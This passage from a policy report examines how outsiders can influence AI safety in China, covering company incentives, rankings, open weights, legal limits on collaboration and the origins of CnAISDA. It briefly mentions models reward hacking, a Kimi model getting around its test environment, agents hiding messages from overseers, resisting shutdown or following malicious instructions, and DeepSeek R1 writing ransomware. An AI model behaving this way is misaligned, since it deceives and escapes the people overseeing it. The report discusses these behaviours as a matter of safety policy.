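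These positions conflict less than they appear to. McGuire's argument applies most strongly to a treaty capping what each side may train, which almost nobody expects soon, while Sheehan's applies most strongly to exchanges that would help China even if the United States learned nothing. McGuire and Sheehan still disagree about what to do with export controls in the meantime, and about whether small exchanges lead to larger commitments or merely let Beijing look cooperative.

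The incident channel could provide evidence on whether pressure is necessary. If China names a contact, agrees on a definition and sends engineers from the CAC or CAICT while American chip rules stay the same, pressure was not necessary for at least those steps. If it asks for chips in return for naming a contact, that would strongly support McGuire's reading. So would a pattern of Chinese concessions after new American restrictions, though cancelled meetings after such restrictions would weaken it. A single case would prove little, because Trump's eagerness for a deal, the trade truce and the summit calendar all change at the same time.

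The content of the first real notification would reveal more than any of this. China loses nothing by reporting an accident with an American model, but promptly warning that a Chinese company's agent had broken into a foreign network would embarrass the company and its regulator. Such a warning would be hard to dismiss as a show for diplomats.

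## Influence through AI companies and markets

A Chinese company can make its models safer without waiting for Beijing and Washington to agree. It decides what data to train on, how long to test and whether to publish the weights, and Chinese rules leave it a good deal of freedom in these decisions. But at WAIC in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and consider the existing rules a burden. Such laboratories will do more than the law requires only if customers, investors or their own researchers give them a reason.

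Outsiders have some leverage over Chinese AI labs because the labs depend on foreign demand for growth. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video but pay little for text and general assistants.

### Foreign buyers and regulators

By April 2025 a growing number of Japanese municipalities and companies had barred staff from using DeepSeek's AI for work, according to The Japan News' *DeepSeek AI Model Generates Information Usable in Crime* (2025). They did so mainly because DeepSeek stored data in China. Takashi Yoshikawa, of a Tokyo security firm, had also got DeepSeek's R1 model to write ransomware, which ChatGPT and other models refused to do.

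Customers can solve the data problem, their main complaint, by running an open-weight model on their own computers, without any change by the developer. That complaint therefore gave DeepSeek little reason to stop R1 from writing ransomware. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs.

Buyers who care about safety would have to make it a condition of purchase, for example by setting a maximum failure rate on an independent test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 such benchmarks, launched by the startup Gray Swan. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases, while open-weight models from Z.ai and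 Moonshot were among the worst. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent, so a buyer could not solve the problem just by avoiding Chinese models.

The European Union can go further and impose fines. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The largest Chinese models probably exceed the threshold, though developers rarely publish the figures needed to check. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent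 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can also stay out of the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. The Commission's first list of signatories to its voluntary code of practice, published in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The threat of fines will work best on companies that want to keep existing European customers.

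### Cloud hosts and investors

Cloud companies can test a model before they offer it to customers. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure service in January 2025 after testing it, and its president, Brad Smith, later told the US Senate that Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful effects. That may have protected Azure's customers, but it did not affect copies that other people had downloaded.

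A host would put more pressure on a developer by refusing to offer its model until the developer fixed it. Developers have reason to want other companies to host their models. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. But any host can download published weights, so if one refuses to offer the model, customers may go to another.

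Investors have more at stake in a company's reputation. Moonshot's last private funding round valued it at about $50 billion, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力*. A major cyberattack traced to its model shortly before the listing could cost its shareholders a great deal. Investors could require outside testing before they invest, but there is little public evidence that those backing Chinese laboratories have done so.

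Some of these investors are also part of the party-state. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments want shares in other startups. Companies planning to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. A state shareholder can protect a company from commercial pressure, including pressure over safety.

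### What the rankings measure

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit, wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise put profit before safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The highest possible score was 4.3.

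| Company | Overall | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | F | F | F |

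The Chinese companies did worst on assessing dangerous abilities before release and better on current harms, a category that includes scores on public safety benchmarks. One would expect this pattern because their regulators mostly check what chatbots say. The reviewers wrote that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. They called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

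The index partly measures disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Z.ai answered the institute's survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so those two companies may have tests or procedures that the reviewers never saw. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

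Zeng Yi was one of the index's seven reviewers, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to dismiss their grades as a foreign judgment. But no Chinese company's grade rose in this edition, and two fell. A poor grade does a company little harm unless customers or recruits act on it, and Chinese users choosing a chatbot have probably never heard of the index.

### Promises and peer norms

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only company from mainland China among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk they considered intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute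 found that Z.ai had not published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, run adversarial tests on their models, protect data, be more open about how their models work and support research on frontier safety. These promises are easier to keep than the Seoul commitments because they do not require a company to say when it would stop developing or deploying a model, and there is no penalty for breaking them. They are mainly useful to outside actors as a text to quote when asking a signatory for its test results.

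The institute found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. A researcher at Alibaba who wants the company to make such a promise can no longer tell managers that all the leading foreign laboratories have made one.

Research norms can lead AI companies to disclose more where public promises do not. When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to the journal *Nature*, the reviewers asked for more information, and the version published in September 2025 included more about the training data and the model's safety. In return, DeepSeek gained a scientific distinction that few AI companies have. DeepSeek had released the model eight months before publication, so the reviewers could not delay it.

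In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, told staff it was creating a safety team called Model-Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the team's work includes the safety of AI agents and the risk that models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese developers had mostly left such work to company-wide compliance departments, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate team for it.

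The department was hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its models, and said it would seek outside validation. Wu used to work at Google, and "preparedness" is also OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks, so foreign practice may well have influenced the department's design. ByteDance has a reason to keep its promise on computing power, since safety researchers in California can easily find another employer. It has not said publicly whether the department can delay a release, which will matter more than the department's size.

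### Two companies that accepted a cost

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners controlled access. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

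Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected, though Z.ai had trained it on hacking tasks and must have expected some improvement. GLM-5.3 compares better with American models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5 percent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 869 tasks that required a working attack, it completed 130 within six hours each, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed 39.

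A two-week delay is a small sacrifice, and warning that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising. At the same time, Z.ai announced that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, though it later took the list down. It then published the weights.

Moonshot's sacrifice was more lasting. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The restricted model still did better than the previous Kimi. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights with more cyber ability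 than any existing model, an aim that allows it to come close to the best ones.

China had proposed banning exports of some AI hacking technology a week earlier. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before that, so the published draft cannot explain the decision, though the company may have known the proposal was coming. Its stock market listing may also have influenced the decision, as may the British test in which Kimi K3 got around its environment. The public evidence does not show which of these motives mattered.

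DeepSeek's R1 model offers some support for the view that competition overrides safety. Investigators at the security firm Palo Alto Networks thought DeepSeek had probably put speed to market ahead of security measures. Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. That is plausible, but the developers may have an interest in saying so because it supports selling them more chips.

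Z.ai and Moonshot show that a Chinese company will accept a delay or a less capable model when the danger is specific and its own customers could be among the victims. Neither company abandoned a model or fell far behind its rivals. Competition seems to limit, but not eliminate, what a company will sacrifice for safety. An outside actor is therefore more likely to succeed with a request that would delay a company by weeks or lower its benchmark scores by a few points than with one that would make it lose its place in the market.

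### Why open weights are the hardest case

Companies publish their models' weights mainly for business reasons. Free models attract foreign users who would not send their data to a Chinese server, and other companies' computers can handle some of the computing. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for commercial reasons.

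Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says the state also benefits from open releases, which have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may make people who build on it think better of China. In July, Xi urged the audience at WAIC to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Around the same time, officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the best models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have known this, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the limits may be narrower than they sound.

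A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. When it hosts the model itself, it can block a user, repair a safeguard or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to other people's copies. The page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month, and by then users had also posted 37 compressed versions. All of these copies would still work if Z.ai deleted the page. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model.

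Removing dangerous data before training is a more lasting safeguard than a rule telling the model to refuse, because a user can restore the missing knowledge only with further training. A user with enough data and computing power can still do that. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Someone else with GLM-5.2's weights could attempt the same, even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* describes methods for erasing risky knowledge or making safeguards harder to remove. Researchers have found that these methods can weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined user, so they are better as an extra precaution than as a reason to publish a model's weights.

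Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards could be free to download about six months later.

An outside actor could ask a developer to release a model in stages, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes, and to open it further only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. The developer would first offer the model through its own service, then give security researchers access, and publish the weights last. Tests of the model should include a version deliberately retrained to remove its safeguards, since criminals would use that version. The delay should also give software maintainers time to repair the flaws the model has found, and two weeks is short for software as widely used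 as the Linux kernel.

The developer also has to say in advance which result would keep the weights closed. Otherwise the stages only delay a release it has already decided on. Foreign customers who want to run the model themselves would object to closed weights, so the condition should be narrow, such as the model giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Z.ai accepted the principle when it signed the Seoul commitments, and Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have written red lines that it could adopt. A large customer could ask Z.ai to publish its threshold before the next release.

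## Legal limits and suspicion in the outsider's own country

An American researcher who wanted to help Z.ai test its next model would have to check US law first. The US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025 and added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. Emailing unpublished safety tests to either organisation could require a licence, although the researcher could normally post the same tests online for anyone to download.

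### Which rules affect which work

Most contact with Chinese researchers is legal in the United States and Britain. The restrictions apply to particular exchanges of technology, money or political help, and some depend on who the partner is.

| Rule | Safety work it could affect | Safety work it plainly does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A shared evaluation that uses unpublished attack tools | A published joint paper |
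| Entity List | Unpublished code or technical help for a listed partner | Testing that partner's open-weight model at home |
| US Treasury sanctions | A grant or fee to a person or body on the blocked list | A grant to a university with no link to anyone listed |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Lobbying in the US at a Chinese institute's request | A paid technical talk in Shanghai |
| US outbound investment rules | Buying a stake in a Chinese AI developer | Grants, papers and talks |
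| US research security conditions | A joint paper by a federally funded university | A privately funded group's own research |
| British National Security Act | Joint research that a Chinese intelligence service secretly funds | Reading and citing Chinese papers |

US export controls cover know-how as well as goods. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in a California laboratory can count as an export to China. Public information is exempt, and so is "fundamental research", whose results the researchers are free to publish and intend to share. A joint paper on agents that resist shutdown would normally be exempt. A shared evaluation may not be if both sides agree to keep the questions and scores secret. Such secrecy can therefore make an exchange harder to carry out legally, even though it helps make the exchange acceptable to both governments.

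Software that loses the exemption does not always need a licence. Exporters can usually send ordinary testing software to a Chinese university without one, but they need one to send it to an organisation on the Entity List. Controls are stricter on tools for breaking into computers, though there is an exemption for reporting vulnerabilities.

Treasury sanctions bar Americans from paying or providing services to anyone on the blocked list. The US outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, ban some investments in Chinese developers of very powerful or military AI and require investors to report others. These rules might therefore prevent an American fund from buying a stake in a private Chinese laboratory to demand outside safety tests.

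FARA, passed in 1938, requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at a foreign principal's request to register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a private organisation as well as a government. Genuine academic work is exempt, but the exemption does not cover political activity. A speaker who accepts a fee in Shanghai and later briefs Congress on her own initiative is much safer legally than one whose host asked her to give the briefing.

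Research funding conditions may discourage more collaboration than any of these laws. The Defense Department is barred from funding research at any organisation that works with a university on its 1286 list of Chinese institutions, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). In August 2026 the department said it would investigate 30 American universities and colleges over such links. In October John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked it to add 58 more Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, and 62 laboratories to the list.

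Adding Tsinghua to the list would affect AI safety more than adding almost any other institution, since Xue Lan, CISS and two founders of the IDAIS dialogues are all based there. An American university would then have to consider whether holding a joint seminar was worth the risk to its defence grants. A non-profit with no Pentagon money could continue working with Tsinghua, though its American academic partners might withdraw.

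A joint paper's acknowledgements can also cause trouble years later. IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* describes a 2024 paper by Stanford and Chinese co-authors that credited NASA funding. The Wolf Amendment requires NASA and the researchers it funds to get special authorisation to work bilaterally with Chinese institutions, and two lawmakers asked whether anyone had obtained it. Fox News' *'Serious concerns'* reports that Moolenaar has also asked the National Science Foundation to pause a $67 million research security programme because the universities building its tools for spotting risky partners had published jointly with Chinese military-linked institutions.

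### MI5's warning about a research funder

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told universities to review any work with the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 alleged that the institute's main purpose was to fund research that improves the spying technology of China's Ministry of State Security. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

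Some of these subjects overlap with AI safety. For example, researchers study whether AI agents can hide messages to one another in harmless-looking text, because people could not supervise agents that did this. An intelligence service might also be interested in a method for detecting such messages, or for producing them in a test.

The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said that academic exchanges were lawful and benefited both countries, according to Infobae's *Las universidades británicas piden a sus académicos revelar vínculos con China* (2026).

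Mondaq's *MI5 Warning* describes all of the academics as unwitting. MI5 itself said only that many had acted in good faith and that some may not have known CGTRI was paying.

What the academics knew matters under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023. That section makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that this is likely (Stan, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, 2026). Section 17 covers taking a material benefit, such as a research grant, from such a service. Senior managers can also be personally liable if their university commits an offence through their neglect, according to *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

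Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) argues that anyone CGTRI supports now ought to know about its links to the ministry. This argument is harder to apply to an academic who doesn't know CGTRI is involved. A court would probably ask what checks the academic had made, and Wonkhe notes that it is very difficult to trace the original source of an overseas partner's money.

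Asking who pays the British team is therefore not enough. For a joint study of AI agents, a British university could reasonably do the following:

- Ask the Chinese partner to name, in writing, the original source of every grant behind the project, including grants that pay only its own staff.
- Search the partner's earlier papers for CGTRI, for its other English name, the China Academy of General Technology, and for its Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院.
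- Require notice of any new funder, with a right to withdraw.
- Consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, and keep a record of its advice.

A partner at a Chinese state university may be unable to answer the first question fully, because the funder may have disguised its role or the information may be confidential. The British side then has to decide whether the work is harmless enough to continue without a full answer. A study of covert communication is probably not harmless enough to continue on that basis.

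British export controls can also cover technical help given abroad, and the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme requires people to register political work they do in Britain at a foreign power's direction. When the scheme began in July 2025, its stricter tier, which covers much more than politics, applied to Russia and Iran but not China.

### Congress and non-profits

Members of Congress have also questioned the China ties of organisations other than universities. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists a letter from the House Select Committee on China to the Heartland China Association, an American exchange group. The committee suggested that the association might be an unregistered foreign agent and demanded details of all its programmes in China, its agreements with Chinese partners, its foreign funding and its communications with certain US officials.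 Nine representatives made a similar complaint about the Energy Foundation, whose Chinese programme is the closest model for AI safety funders.

AI safety groups have attracted the same suspicion without any link to China. Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, had registered under FARA. He cited its comments in US government consultations and a San Francisco conference on safety frameworks that it had co-hosted. ICNL's entries on these three groups describe requests and allegations, not findings that anyone broke the law.

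In 2026 lawmakers scrutinised campaigns against American data centres. In July six House members wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). In September two committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities whether donor-advised funds, which can keep donors anonymous, had been used to hide foreign-directed money. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a partisan account, notes that OpenAI had found China-linked accounts posing as American opponents of data centres. OpenAI did not claim that foreigners directed ordinary opposition.

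These inquiries concern money and influence entering the United States, whereas a grant to a Chinese university sends money out. But a non-profit that runs exchanges with China and also campaigns for AI regulation at home could easily attract both kinds of suspicion. It would be easier to defend if it named its donors publicly and kept separate budgets for the two programmes.

Even a public discussion with Chinese experts can draw political criticism. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to speak at a Senate event. Domino Theory reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". By September Bessent was leading the official AI dialogue with China. He had presumably objected to Chinese experts advising on American regulation rather than to all dialogue with China, but the organiser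 of a public event in Washington could not count on critics to make that distinction.

Congress is divided over working with China on AI. In September the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) urged Trump to coordinate with China on safety testing and incident reporting, and a group of House Democrats also called for AI diplomacy.

There is little public evidence that a funder has ended an AI safety programme in China because of this pressure. But foundations rarely announce the grants they decide not to make, so the effect could be larger than it appears. Small groups are likely to suffer most, because the legal fees for answering a demand for years of correspondence can exceed the cost of the exchange.

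### Does safety research make Chinese AI stronger?

Some of the suspicion has a technical basis, because a method that makes a model more obedient usually makes it more useful too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to make the systems follow human wishes. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT.

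*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Helping DeepSeek fix this would protect its customers, many of them outside China, but it would also give the Chinese military more reliable agents if it uses the same models. Remler, a former State Department adviser now at a Washington think tank, argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Party, though he accepts that practical obstacles slow military adoption.

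Defenders of cooperation reply that Chinese developers can already read published safety research, so a joint paper gives them little extra. This is convincing for the paper itself, but less so for months of working together, when an experienced engineer passes on tricks and failed approaches that nobody writes down.

In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They found two areas that may be suitable: verification, meaning ways to check that a developer or country is keeping its promises, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing.

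The same questions help with individual projects. A form for reporting an escaped agent reveals almost nothing about how to build such an agent. A test of whether an agent leaves its assigned environment is riskier to share if it comes with instructions for bringing out the model's full abilities. A question bank on making pathogens could be dangerous in any country, and its owners should probably share only the scoring method.

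A topic that looks safe on this basis can still be a bad choice with a particular partner. The 1286 list has the opposite weakness, because it does not distinguish a seminar on incident reports from a project on missile guidance if the same university hosts both. A foundation therefore needs to check both the topic and the partner.

### Complicity and spying

Contact can also lend respectability to a government that censors and imprisons its critics. Remler calls China's AI rules "an instrument of political control" and says that Beijing uses the undefined term "AI safety" abroad to mask what the term means at home. A foreign scientist who praises Chinese safety policy at a conference hosted by the state censor may help Beijing hide that meaning.

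His description fits the registration of chatbots better than TC260's work on models that deceive testers or resist shutdown. An AI agent that escapes could harm Chinese dissidents as well as officials, and foreign scientists do not endorse a government by helping to prevent that. The objection is therefore much stronger against a keynote speech at a CAC conference than against a joint test of AI agents. Foreign participants can also refuse to work on projects with the police and insist on their right to publish.

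People who hope to be invited back to China have reason to keep quiet about censorship and arrests, and no contract clause removes that incentive. Funders could partly address this by supporting human rights researchers separately, without requiring them to stay on good terms with Chinese institutes.

Intelligence gathering is harder to separate from the purpose of a dialogue. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and foreign participants in unofficial talks generally want their Chinese colleagues to report to officials. Participants usually protect technical secrets by saying only what they would be willing to publish, but others there can still learn who works on what and who might welcome extra income.

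MI5's director-general warned in 2025 that Chinese spies were using fake job advertisements to get information from British professionals. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries issued a similar warning about online job platforms. A fee for a public lecture on published work is unlikely to be a problem, but a speaker should be much more careful if the host then offers to pay for a private report on what colleagues at a frontier laboratory are working on.

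## How far outside ideas have changed Chinese AI policy

Funders who accept these legal and political risks need reason to think that outside ideas change Chinese policy. Several Chinese rules and institutions resemble foreign ones, but that doesn't prove influence, because governments facing the same technology can reach similar answers independently.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Political scientists explain single decisions with a method called process tracing. A researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. Five kinds of evidence matter when the question is whether a foreign idea changed a Chinese policy:

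- **Matching text.** An unusual phrase that appears in both places is much better evidence than a common word such as "safety".
- **Order of events.** The idea must have reached China before officials acted on it. A match in timing proves little, but a mismatch rules the idea out.
- **A known carrier.** Someone must have known the foreign idea and had access to the people drafting the policy.
- **Testimony.** A participant's account is worth most when the participant gains nothing from the claim.
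- **A rival explanation.** Officials may have had enough domestic reasons to do the same thing anyway.

Evidence should change a researcher's mind only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China created a safety body mainly to join a foreign network, and a 60 percent chance that it had domestic reasons. She then learns that the body's website is only in English. She would expect this of 75 percent of bodies created mainly to join a foreign network, but of only 15 percent of those created for domestic reasons.

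In 100 such cases, 40 bodies would exist for foreign contact, and 30 of them would have an English-only website. Nine of the other 60 would also have one. So 30 of the 39 bodies with English-only websites would exist for foreign contact, and her estimate should rise from 40 to 77 percent. If she had instead learned that the body's leaders often talk about AI risk, her estimate would rise only to 43 percent (36 out of 84), because she would expect such talk at 90 percent of the bodies that exist for foreign contact and 80 percent of the others.

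She could also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If she treated a launch event abroad as a separate clue, as strong as the website, she would reach 94 percent. But a body with an English-only website would probably hold its launch abroad in any case, so the second clue should add much less.

Published accounts of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, overlap in the same way. The AI Frontiers article draws largely on the paper by Singer and colleagues, who thank Sheehan for comments on their drafts. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations.

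### Why China created CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the November 2023 Bletchley summit, which China attended. A year later, the Biden administration was due to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts working on AI policy told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. He does not name these contacts.

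Other evidence supports his account. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist. The next month Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to create one so that it could join the growing network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Both had helped found the IDAIS dialogues, so they met foreign safety researchers regularly. Their argument closely matched what the foreign contacts had reportedly said.

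Government bodies then spent the late summer and autumn debating the idea and competing to control the new institute. Would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. At the United Nations in September, Zeng Yi showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that no Chinese institute was ready by November and that the network started without China. CnAISDA made its first public appearance in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. Chinese officials continued the project after the November meeting, so they probably wanted a lasting place in such talks rather than just an invitation to that one. Some may also have had domestic reasons.

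The best domestic explanation starts with the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of the Party's leadership that called for a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. China also had the necessary expertise. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified government-linked institutions that were already doing work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

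However, CnAISDA had no power over Chinese developers, and a government that mainly wanted to supervise AI would have given it some. In 2025 it also had no website in Chinese. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly so that China could take part in global discussions. Foreign pressure therefore explains CnAISDA's existence and timing better than the Party's decision does.

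China's institute is a network of existing organisations, more likely because of competition inside the Chinese government than because of foreign pressure. A network spared officials from choosing one competitor over the others. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, but China is unlikely to have copied them, because Zeng showed his slide before Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and before France and India announced theirs in January 2025.

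### Members, powers and record

CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which works under MIIT and provides services to industry associations, is a surprising member because it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industry's interests.

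CnAISDA cannot require a company to hand over a model, and it does not test models itself. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat, and suggests that the government had not yet decided how to organise AI safety work.

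CnAISDA's relationship with the government is only partly public. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, said that several institutions had established it with government support. Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. Sheehan cannot tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

CnAISDA's public work has consisted mostly of statements and meetings. At the Paris launch, it circulated proposals for cooperation on risks that could be "catastrophic or existential". The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. The Chinese text mentions the same risks and proposes early warning, but leaves out the word "thresholds". This omission matters more than most differences in translation because a threshold would require naming a level of danger.

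In July 2025 CnAISDA organised the first main session on safety at WAIC. Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, then head of CAICT, warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four months later, CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, still left such weapons out of its risk ranking.

The session also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Signatories now promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", which the text did not define, and to take part in international discussions of AI safety. The new version dropped references to AI agents and robots. A website listed 43 ways companies were carrying out the commitments, but too vaguely to show what any one company did.

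Concordia counts five signatories in addition to the original 17, while AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both could be right if DeepSeek stayed on the original list without endorsing the new text.

At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the Chinese delegation was smaller and made fewer announcements than in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. CnAISDA was still active that July, when it held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States and officials from foreign embassies. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, Tsinghua researchers presented safety tests there, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher presented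 a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety work is.

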